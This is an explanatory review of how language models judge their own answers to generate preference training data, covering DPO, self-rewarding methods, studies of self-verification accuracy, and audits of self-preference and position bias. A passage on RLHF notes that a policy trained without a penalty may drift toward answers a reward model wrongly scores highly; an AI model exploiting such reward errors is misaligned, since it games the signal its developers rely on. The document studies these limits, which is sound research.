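# Language models as judges of their own answers: how reliable the preferences are and what they do for self-improvement

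## How a model's own judgements become training data

Self-preferring trains a large language model on its own preferences. The model writes several answers to a prompt and judges which are better, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like those more probable. Researchers call the model that writes the answers and is trained on the judgements the *policy*. The *judge* is the model that compares the answers, and in self-preferring it is the policy itself or an earlier copy of it. A *response pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one of which the judge prefers.

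*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the loop into generation, verification and update. During generation, the model draws each next word at random from its own probabilities, so the same prompt yields different answers. If it always chose the most probable word, every run would give the same answer and there would be no alternatives to judge. Verification scores each answer or picks a winner from each pair. The update adjusts the weights to favour the higher-scoring or winning answers, and the updated model can then generate a new batch. For the loop to help, the answers have to vary in quality, the scores have to reflect that quality, and the updated model has to retain the benefit of the selection.

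A model might improve by training on its own judgements because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who could not have found a proof may still notice that its fourth step does not follow. Song and colleagues hypothesise that language models can also check their own answers more easily than they can produce them, but this has to be tested empirically.

### Preference training, with and without people

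*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, which takes its preferences from people. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by humans. They then show people pairs of model answers and ask which is better, since most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of the survey's examples, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. The human rater preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over the one that said "Jacob Zuma".

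From many such labels the developers train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives any answer a single number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the labels. If w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one and r the reward, then

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 predicts that people prefer w 50% of the time, and a gap of 1 predicts about 73%. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

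In the last stage, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model (usually the policy as it stood before this stage). Because the reward model is only an approximation, a policy trained without this penalty may drift towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

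Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the reward model. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Turned round, this means that the reward of an answer equals β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing but the probabilities of the two answers. The loss for one pair is

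−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] ).

Training on it raises the probability of w relative to l, with the reference model as the baseline. This training requires only a list of pairs with a winner in each, which a judge can provide.

The training procedure changes little when a model replaces the human raters. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary reward model on a language model's labels, and in a variant they dropped the reward model and used the judge's score directly as the reward. Other researchers turn the verdicts into pairs for DPO, or discard every answer below some score and fine-tune on the rest. The model's labels cost less than human ones, by a factor of more than ten in Lee, Phatale and colleagues' estimate. A judge can also assess new answers throughout training, whereas a reward model learns from answers the policy wrote at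 the start and goes "stale" as the policy changes.

When a model judges its own answers to produce training data, nobody else catches a wrong label. If the judge marks the worse answer as preferred, the DPO loss pushes the policy towards that answer as strongly as if the label were correct. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that using one model both to answer and to judge makes it difficult to ensure that the rewards are accurate.

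### Reading a judgement out of a model

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To get a judgement from the model, a researcher has to decide which of those probabilities, or which part of the generated text, to treat as the judgement.

Some methods score one answer at a time. Song and colleagues ask the model to label an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" and use the probability of "Correct" as the score. Another option is to ask for a mark from 1 to 10. Lee, Phatale and colleagues compute the probability of each of the ten marks and average the marks, weighted by those probabilities, instead of using the single mark the model writes. If the model puts 0.2 on a mark of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, the score is 7.1. Two answers that would both have received a 7 may then get different scores, which helps because DPO cannot learn from a tie.

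The model can also write an assessment before it gives the mark. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, use a prompt with five criteria worth a point each and ask for a justification of up to 100 words, followed by the total. They average three totals because the total varies from run to run, and pair the highest-scoring of four answers with the lowest. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that written reasoning consistently brought the model's labels closer to human preferences. However, the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the model states it, so the probability of the verdict is near 0 or 1 and no longer shows how close the decision was. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, dealt with this by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

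In pairwise judging, the model is given both answers in one prompt, labelled A and B, and picks the better one. Suppose the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, are 2.0 for "A" and 1.2 for "B". The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Here e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.2 is about 3.32, so the probability of "A" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.32), or about 0.69. This probability is the *preference strength* for the first answer. With two options, the softmax is the same function as σ in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the preference strength depends only on the gap between the logits, here 0.8.

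Some of that gap may come from the order of the answers rather than their quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most favoured the first answer. The common remedy is to ask again with the order reversed. Suppose the logits are now 1.7 for "A" and 1.5 for "B". The answer that was A is now in position B, and its strength is only 0.45. The average over both orders is 0.57. Each gap can be read as a combination of 0.3 in favour of the answer and 0.5 in favour of the first position. Adding them gives the original 0.8, and subtracting the second from the first gives the −0.2 of the second run. On that reading, position contributed more to the first verdict than quality did.

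*From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes a rule that counts two inconsistent verdicts as a tie, which would remove this pair. If the verdicts are averaged instead, the first answer still wins, and ordinary DPO treats the pair exactly as it would treat one with a strength of 0.95. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects that asking twice doubles the judging time without making the judge more reliable, and recommends fine-tuning the judge on examples in both orders instead. The objection is partly fair, because averaging can remove a constant bias towards one position but can't help the judge detect a difference in quality that it has missed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) still lists position swapping as the most common countermeasure.

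Researchers also disagree about whether a strength of 0.69 can be read as a probability. It can if people prefer the favoured answer in 69% of the pairs with that strength. Bai and colleagues found the probabilities of their 52-billion-parameter model reasonably well calibrated in this sense. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) worked with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*. They argue that such likelihoods must be calibrated before they can be taken as confidence, and they use only the ranking of the two answers.

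The number of pairs to judge grows quickly with the number of answers, and eight answers already make 28. A knockout tournament finds a winner in seven comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. If the judge picks the better of any two answers 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, the best of the eight wins all three rounds only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

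Some training signals don't require asking the model a question. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy, so training on it makes probable answers more probable. The paper classifies this as "LLM-as-a-judge", but a theorem about this reward does not automatically apply to a model that reads two answers and chooses between them.

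### Whose judgement counts as the model's own

The word "self" covers at least three arrangements. In Yuan and colleagues' work, the current policy is the judge. The model scores its own answers in each round, and the trained model then judges the next round, so judging can get better or worse from round to round.

Lee, Kim and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model as the judge. They first fine-tune one model both to answer prompts and to compare answers, then make two copies of it. They train one copy and freeze the other, which judges every new pair of answers and also serves as the reference model in DPO. The frozen judge cannot get worse during training, but it cannot improve either. Like a reward model, it stays fixed while the policy changes. It may be less prone to becoming outdated because it was never trained on a narrow set of early answers, but this does not guarantee that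 it judges later answers as well as earlier ones.

A looser use of "self-improvement" lets the judge be another model of the same family. In one experiment by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, a general instruction-following version of Google's PaLM 2 XS judged a PaLM 2 XS that they had fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They did not call this strict self-improvement, and reserved that term for a dialogue experiment in which the judge and the initial policy had the same weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) also allows outside teachers and reward models, provided that the loop runs without continuous human labelling. Evidence of "self-improvement" in this sense may therefore come from systems in which the model never judged itself.

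The idea developed over about eighteen months. Bai and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback in December 2022, usually using a pretrained model separate from the policy as the judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI labels with human ones in September 2023. Self-rewarding followed in January 2024 and on-policy self-judgment in February. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the current policy, not from a stored dataset. In May 2024, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues gave the practice the name used here in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* and added the strength of each preference to the training signal.

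Self-preferring, a training procedure, is easily confused with *self-preference bias*, a judge's tendency to rate its own text above another's by more than quality warrants. In self-preferring, the model wrote both answers in the pair, so the verdict would not change if the judge added the same bonus to everything it had written. The bias does harm when the model's answers compete with somebody else's, for instance when the same model grades the finished policy against a rival.

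A model choosing between two of its own answers may still be biased. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, note that judges can favour models similar to themselves, which suggests that they favour a style of writing rather than authorship itself. If so, a model could still favour whichever of its two answers is more typical of its writing. A preference for longer answers also still affects the choice, since one of the two is usually longer.

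### Accuracy on which pairs?

*Judging accuracy* is the share of response pairs on which the judge agrees with human labels or with a known correct answer; guessing gives 50%. It depends heavily on who wrote the responses. Yuan and colleagues tested their judge on Open Assistant, a collection of human-written answers ranked by other people, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also used Open Assistant to measure agreement with humans. Zhai and colleagues used existing human-labelled sets of dialogues and summaries. These tests show whether a model can judge in general, but they don't measure its accuracy on the pairs it will train on.

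A model's own pairs are probably harder to judge than those in test sets. Two samples from one model tend to share their style and often their mistakes, while test sets may leave out the close calls. For summaries, Lee, Phatale and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human raters had been highly confident. As a model improves, its remaining errors are also likely to become subtler. Song and colleagues avoid the mismatch by having models check their own solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so someone has to collect new human labels for each new policy, which is the expense that self-judgement was meant to remove.

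Two questions remain. Does a model judge its own answers accurately enough for training on those judgements to improve it? And what makes some models better at judging their own answers than others? The evidence comes from tests of judgement alone, audits of judges' biases, training experiments and developers' own reports.

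## Tests without training: can models tell their better answers from their worse ones?

The simplest way to test whether a model can judge its own answers requires no training. A researcher has the model write several answers to each question and choose the best, then compares the chosen answers with ones drawn at random from the same samples. If the model chooses no better than chance, its judgements are of little use for training.

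### Choosing one answer from several

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, ran this test on 14 models, from the small Phi-3-mini to GPT-4-turbo. They used four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), TriviaQA (17,944 general-knowledge questions), TruthfulQA (817 questions testing truthfulness) and MT-Bench (160 open-ended instructions, with GPT-4 marking the answers out of 10). Each model first wrote several answers. It then received them all in one prompt, with a few worked examples of judging, and gave the number of the answer it judged best.

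Choosing among their own answers made little difference to the models' average accuracy, which fell by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on TriviaQA and rose by 0.1 on TruthfulQA. LLaMA-3 70B improved on GSM8K, from 77.7% to 78.8%. The average drop on TriviaQA was due to LLaMA-2 7B, which fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The other 13 models gained 0.2 points on average.

Choosing at random would leave the score unchanged on average, so it would not explain LLaMA-2 7B's fall of 16.9 points. Some of the fall may come from the scoring rule, because Jiang and colleagues gave a model the score of its worst candidate when it failed to output a valid number. They report that the average rate of such failures was often less than 5%, and a 5% rate can lower the score by at most 5 points. Either LLaMA-2 7B failed far more often than that, or it tended to pick wrong answers over right ones.

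Jiang and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that a model choosing among its own answers does no better than drawing one at random. They rejected it only if a gain as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They reported failing to reject it in 54 of 56 experiments. But they kept GPT-4-turbo out of MT-Bench to avoid having GPT-4 grade itself, so one of the 56 was never run and the count should be 53 of 55. Both rejections came on TriviaQA, the largest benchmark, where LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1.

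Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K, and a gain at least that large would arise by chance 12% of the time. That implies the model needed a gain of about 3 points to pass the test, so a real advantage of 1 or 2 points would usually go undetected. The design also adds noise by comparing the model's choice with one random draw per question instead of the average over all the candidates.

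Jiang and colleagues single out four stronger models: LLaMA-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. These models scored higher when choosing in 14 of their 15 experiments. If choosing made no difference, each experiment would be equally likely to come out either way, and a result at least this favorable to choosing would occur about once in 2,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because the models answered the same questions and Jiang and colleagues selected the models after seeing the results. Even so, a small advantage for strong models fits the data better than no advantage.

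Changing the prompt did not prevent the weaker models' losses. LLaMA-2 13B Chat lost 5.5 points on GSM8K with the standard prompt, 5.9 with twice as many worked examples and 6.8 with three times as many. Neither adding written reasoning to the examples nor having the model score each candidate separately made much difference.

Jiang and colleagues also made the wrong answers easier to spot. For TriviaQA, they replaced them with correct answers to other questions, and for GSM8K, they multiplied or divided them by 100. The models then chose better on both benchmarks, and by a wide margin on TriviaQA. They had evidently understood the judging task but had trouble telling their own mistakes from their correct answers. This supports the suspicion that a model's own response pairs are harder to judge than those in most test sets.

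Jiang and colleagues suspect that next-word training is part of the cause, since it gives a model practice at writing answers but not at choosing between them. They tested Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, two models trained to fill gaps in text, which gained 4.2 to 6.0 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. But the Flan models' training data also differs from that of the other models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training method caused the gains.

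### Scoring every answer

Song and colleagues measured the size of the advantage that Jiang and colleagues had tested for. They used base models, which have had no instruction tuning or preference training. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and scored each one, and Song and colleagues discarded the low-scoring answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all 128. On GSM8K, for instance, 76.4% of Qwen-2 7B's answers were correct, and keeping only those it scored at least 8 out of 10 raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points.

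Of the 21 base models in the GSM8K results, 20 had a positive gap when they judged their own answers by writing a short justification and then a score. The gaps were small, at most 3.6 points. Other ways of judging gave larger gains and larger losses. When the score was the probability of the word "Correct" and only the top-scoring fifth of answers was kept, results ranged from a gain of 7.5 points for Yi-1.5 9B to a loss of 5.6 points for Qwen-1.5 14B.

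The difference probably comes from how many answers each method discards. In Song and colleagues' plots, every model gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other mark, so a threshold of 8 removes few answers. Keeping the top fifth removes most of them regardless of score, which helps if the model is a good judge and hurts if it is a bad one. Someone training a model without an answer key can't tell how well it judges, which is a reason to prefer the steadier written marks.

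Tournaments gave inconsistent results across models. Song and colleagues had each model compare its 32 answers in pairs over five knockout rounds until one remained. Qwen-1.5 72B gained 6.4 points this way, its best result with any method, while Llama-3.1 70B lost 0.4.

The scores from different methods correlated only weakly, which suggests that they catch different errors. Song and colleagues therefore kept only the answers that passed several tests. Qwen-2 72B gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from each of three methods alone and 3.7 from all three together. But adding a bad method can make the combination worse. For Qwen-1.5 14B, a written verdict and a written mark together gave a gain of 2.5 points, but adding the probability of "Correct" resulted in a loss of 5.6.

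All these gaps are slightly inflated because Song and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the thresholds that worked best on GSM8K. The best thresholds were similar across models, so a developer could set them on a small model and reuse them on a large one, but Song and colleagues don't expect them to carry over to other tasks.

### Larger models

Larger models are better judges, although the raw gap doesn't show this. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 2.8 points from written marks and Qwen-2 72B only 2.1, but the larger model already answered 81.7% of the questions correctly, against 48.8% for the smaller, so it had less left to gain. Song and colleagues correct for this with a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain still possible. By that measure, the 1.5B model scored 10.0% and the 72B model 14.3%.

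In the Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gap rose from −0.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 15.0% at 72 billion, with a dip at 7 billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that this gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used for pretraining, at a different rate in each family. Part of the rise is arithmetic, because the same gain is a larger share of the errors when there are fewer of them. But the remaining errors are also harder to spot, so a model needs to judge better to achieve the same gain.

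Song and colleagues separated the two effects by having models judge each other's answers. Larger judges produced larger gaps on the same answers, but for a given judge, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers grew. When a model judges itself, the judge and the writer grow together, so the two effects partly cancel out.

Very small models have little or nothing to gain. Song and colleagues write that three of them had no positive gap under nearly all methods, but their full results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had small positive gaps. These were 0.2 to 0.7 points with written verdicts or marks, and several points with the best setting for the probability of "Correct". The trend with size also weakens after instruction tuning. It disappeared in two families of tuned models and held in a third, where they compared only three models.

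### Where the two studies disagree

Jiang and colleagues concluded that models are not reliably better at choosing than at answering, while Song and colleagues concluded that most models above a modest size can improve on their own answers. Both studies tested five of the same base models on GSM8K. The table uses Song and colleagues' results for written marks with a threshold of 8.

| Model | Jiang and colleagues: random pick | Change when the model chooses | Song and colleagues: all answers | Change after filtering |
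|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | +0.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 16.8% | 0.0 | 21.6% | +1.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0% | +2.2 | 48.4% | +3.4 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 38.6% | −3.6 | 45.7% | +2.1 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 77.7% | +1.1 | 74.2% | +2.6 |

The two studies' results differ by 1.5 points or less for four of the five models, and LLaMA-2 70B comes first in both. The results conflict substantially only for LLaMA-3 8B. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe an effect of a point or two. Jiang and colleagues' test would usually miss an effect of that size, while Song and colleagues can detect it because they average over 128 answers per question.

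The remaining difference of about a point could have several causes. Song and colleagues' thresholds favour the judge. Their models also judged one solution at a time, while Jiang and colleagues' models had to compare several in one long prompt, which may be too much for a small base model. But Jiang and colleagues saw little change when they had answers scored separately, which counts against this second explanation. Some of Jiang and colleagues' worst results came from LLaMA-2 Chat models, which lost between 2.8 and 5.9 points on GSM8K. Song and colleagues' main experiments included no comparable models.

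Neither study tests exactly the skill that self-preferring requires. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several answers, and telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than finding the single best. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues accept that their findings do not count against the method, but they suggest that weak judgement may explain why its gains diminish after a few rounds.

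### Mathematics, puzzles and facts

If models improve because checking is easier than solving, the gap should be largest where checking is easiest. Sudoku looks ideal for testing this, because the work needed to solve a puzzle appears to grow exponentially with the size of the grid, while checking a completed grid only requires going through its rows, columns and blocks. Song and colleagues gave their models 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid.

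Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the Sudoku puzzles, and after filtering by its own written verdicts, nearly 26% of the remaining answers were correct. Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to about 7%. For most of the other models, including some with 70 billion parameters, filtering left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. A computer program can easily check a Sudoku, but a language model has to carry out the check in words without losing its place. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a Sudoku.

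The gap almost vanished on factual questions. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, and none gained as much as 1 point. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. The researchers had expected this, because asking a model to check its answer won't give it a fact it never learned.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can recognise a fact without being able to recall it. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that does not exist, and fine-tuned eight models on ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to state each fact and, separately, to say whether a proposed answer was true. The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, and at some points they recognised facts well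 above chance but could state almost none. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

Commercial models showed the same pattern on real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose one person proposes the right score and another a wrong one. If the model's errors on the two are independent, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, which doesn't settle the disagreement. Higher reasoning effort made no meaningful difference.

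This gap appears only for facts that a model has partly learned. With too little exposure to a fact, the model can neither recall nor recognise it, and with enough exposure it can do both. The commercial models never fully managed both for lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For share prices, which appear in many more documents, they managed both from an earlier year than for basketball scores. A benchmark that mixes obscure and familiar facts could therefore show a small average gap even if the gap is large for partly learned facts.

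The two studies also used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied both the true answer and the false one, and did not test whether a model can choose among its own samples. When a model judges its own samples, the true answer must first be among them, and the wrong answers are ones the model itself rates as plausible. Song and colleagues also tested factual questions only with the probability of "Correct", their least stable method. Jiang and colleagues' two significant gains came on TriviaQA, so models have some advantage on factual questions, but it looks small when they judge their own answers.

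Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old one as true. This failure would matter for self-training, because a model that wrote one answer with the old fact and one with the new might approve both without favoring the correct one.

### Models that already check their work

The base models in Song and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often check their own work as they reason. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models, including reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, on nine benchmarks. Each judge read a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing, and then marked the answer correct or incorrect.

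Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the model kept writing new answers until the judge accepted one. In a test on 144 combinations of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, the estimate predicted the real improvement well.

Accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a judge, because it can rise while the judge becomes less useful for selecting correct answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model answers 60% of the problems correctly, the judge is right 78% of the time, and 77% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 17 points over the model's unfiltered answers. If the model answers 90% correctly, the same judge is right 87% of the time, but 95% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of only 5 points.

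Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models judged their own answers. Models that answered more accurately did not gain more from their own judgements, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging those of other models in their family, and most from judging those of other families. A model gained less from another model's judgement when the two models' answers were more alike.

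Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models get most of the benefit of checking their answers while they write them. They searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check adds little if the first has already caught the errors the model can catch. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of four model families that differ in many other ways.

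These results seem to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the age of the models, and they too found larger gains for the older families. The measures also differ. Verifier gain is an absolute number of points, whereas Song and colleagues found a trend with size only after they divided the absolute gap by the room for improvement.

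How well a reasoning model can pick out its better answers also depends on how it judges them. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models write up to 16 solutions to coding and mathematics problems and then choose one. The model either scored each solution on its own from 1 to 10 or read two together and scored both. Scoring in pairs raised the share of problems solved by up to 10% over scoring separately, and it still did better when both methods used the same number of model calls.

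Singh and colleagues argue that a model has no fixed scale when it marks solutions separately, so a plausible wrong solution can get a 9 in one prompt and a sound one an 8 in another. Comparing solutions directly removes the need for a fixed scale. Their method also weights each comparison by the difference in marks, so a 9 against a 3 counts six times as much as a 6 against a 5. Comparing every pair of 16 solutions would take 120 calls. The method used at most 48 comparisons, first comparing each solution with a few others and then comparing solutions that had similar results so far.

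This is encouraging for self-preferring, which needs only comparisons between two answers, not absolute marks. It also means that Lu and colleagues' near-zero gains may understate what reasoning models can do, since they gave their judges one answer at a time. Jiang and colleagues found no such benefit from comparison, but they used older models and put all the candidates in one prompt.

Seeing the reasoning behind an answer can mislead the model judging it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged their own answers immediately after writing them. They approved about as many as when they acted as outside judges with the reasoning visible, but a significantly different number from when the reasoning was hidden. The reasoning misled the judges whether or not they had just written it.

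Some errors seem to be especially hard to detect for the model that made them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared six models as judges of answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. This held after controlling for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general.

### Errors that a model can't fix alone

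A policy would benefit most from judgements on problems it can't yet solve. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested judges on such problems in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini-3-Flash insert four types of error into each, one at a time, to produce 2,000 flawed answers. In one, it removed the condition from a database command, so that a line meant to delete inactive users would delete every user.

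A model then tried to improve each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining what was wrong and once without. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept the cases where only the version written with the comment fixed the error, because they then knew which version a judge should prefer.

In the main experiment, Gemini-3-Flash judged pairs of answers written by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment to fix it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that models struggle to judge answers they can't improve.

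Gemini-3-Flash did much worse on pairs it had written itself, choosing the corrected version in 54.4% of 205 cases. Qwen3-8B did so in 67.6% of 574 pairs of its own. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as an error, so guessing among the three options would score below 50%. Every case was one that the model had failed to fix alone, so these figures don't measure the models' average accuracy on their own answers.

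The drop from 87.7% to 72.2% may also have occurred because the errors that Gemini-3-Flash can't fix are harder for any judge. The stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro was right on 54.6% of Gemini-3-Flash's pairs, almost the same as Gemini-3-Flash itself. Either the pairs were difficult in general or the two Gemini models share weaknesses. On Qwen3-8B's pairs, Gemini-3.1-Pro was right 80.8% of the time, 13 percentage points more than Qwen3-8B itself.

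The inserted errors were easy to detect on their own. When the judge compared each original answer with a copy that differed only by the error, it preferred the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. The rewritten answers differed in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that rewrites without a comment contained more changes of style and fewer of substance. The judge often preferred a restyled answer that still contained the error. Two samples from a policy are more like the rewrites than the near-identical copies, so a test built on such copies would greatly overestimate judging accuracy.

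Gemini-3.1-Pro also judged which rewrites had fixed the error, so the labels depend on another model's judgement. Its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators for the inserted errors, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with comments from real conversations, but agreement was only 0.24 there, so those results deserve much less weight.

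### When the chosen answers become training data

A model seems to judge its own answers well when judging draws on something it did not use to write them. Qwen-2 72B could apply the rules of Sudoku to a finished grid even though it rarely found the solution. On factual questions, it had to rely on much the same memory to answer and to judge, and a reasoning model has often checked its answer before it is asked to judge it. This would explain why ability alone doesn't make a model a good judge of its own answers. All of these models judged without special training, whereas Zhai and colleagues first fine-tune theirs on human-labelled pairs, a step known as preference augmentation.

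If training teaches the policy to write the answers the judge would have chosen, the judge's advantage should disappear. Song and colleagues tested this in the one part of their study that involved training. They took Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, filtered each model's GSM8K answers by its own written verdicts, trained it on the answers that remained, and repeated the process. The advantage fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged by the probability of "Correct" instead, the advantage was nearly gone after one round on GSM8K and after four on MATH, a harder benchmark.

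Accuracy after training can also be misleading. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap had predicted. Song and colleagues traced the extra improvement to formatting. The models had learned to state their final answers in the form required by the benchmark's scoring program, so it now accepted some correct answers that it would previously have marked wrong.

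A single measurement of judging accuracy also can't show whether the errors are random or consistent. A judge with a 20% chance of erring on any question would score 80% in a test without training, and so would a judge that is always wrong on a fifth of the questions and always right on the rest. But over many samples the first judge's errors largely cancel out, while the second judge pushes the policy towards the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions in every round of training.

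When Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answer 64 times, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time for most answers, so asking again would correct few of their mistakes. These repeated mistakes also affected training. After several rounds with itself as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to be right on its first attempt but less likely to produce a correct answer somewhere in a large number of attempts. It had stopped writing some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones that it accepted. This loss did not occur when the true answers were used to judge, but it did with Qwen-1.5 72B as the judge, even though that model was a much better judge than the model being trained.

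## Bias audits: favouring one's own text, longer answers and the first position

Bias audits look for mistakes that a judge makes consistently. Most audits study judges that compare answers from different models, and have found that some favour their own text, longer answers or the answer shown first. Self-preference bias is the most disputed of these, because a good model should often prefer its own answers.

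### Separating bias from merit

Suppose a model and a rival answer 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right on each question. The model is right on 80. When it judges the pairs, it chooses its own answer on 76 of those 80 questions and on 12 of the other 20, so it judges 84% of the pairs correctly. It chooses its own answer 88 times, which is only 8 more than the number it got right, because its 12 errors in its own favour are partly offset by 4 errors in the rival's favour. The harm comes from the 20 questions it got wrong, where it chose its own answer 60% of the time.

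Even that 60% may have little to do with authorship. A model that couldn't answer a question may also fail to recognise the correct answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. If the judge also chose a third model's wrong answer on 11 of the 20 questions, favouritism would explain only 1 of the 12 times it chose its own wrong answer.

An audit needs a measure of each answer's quality. Questions with known answers give the clearest measure, but they only cover areas such as mathematics, programming and multiple-choice tests. For open-ended writing, auditors compare the judge's ratings with those of people or other models. Other models cost less than people, but they have their own biases, so the judge may be right when it disagrees with them.

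### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, picking the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its own from human summaries but not from those of the other models.

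All three models favoured their own summaries. The study could detect bias without human labels because two judges assessed the same pairs. If one judge gives its own summaries an average preference strength of 0.60 and the other gives its own 0.55, the total is 1.15. Judges that agreed would total 1, so at least one of them rates its own summaries too highly. The totals exceeded 1 for each pair of models, but this doesn't show which judge was biased.

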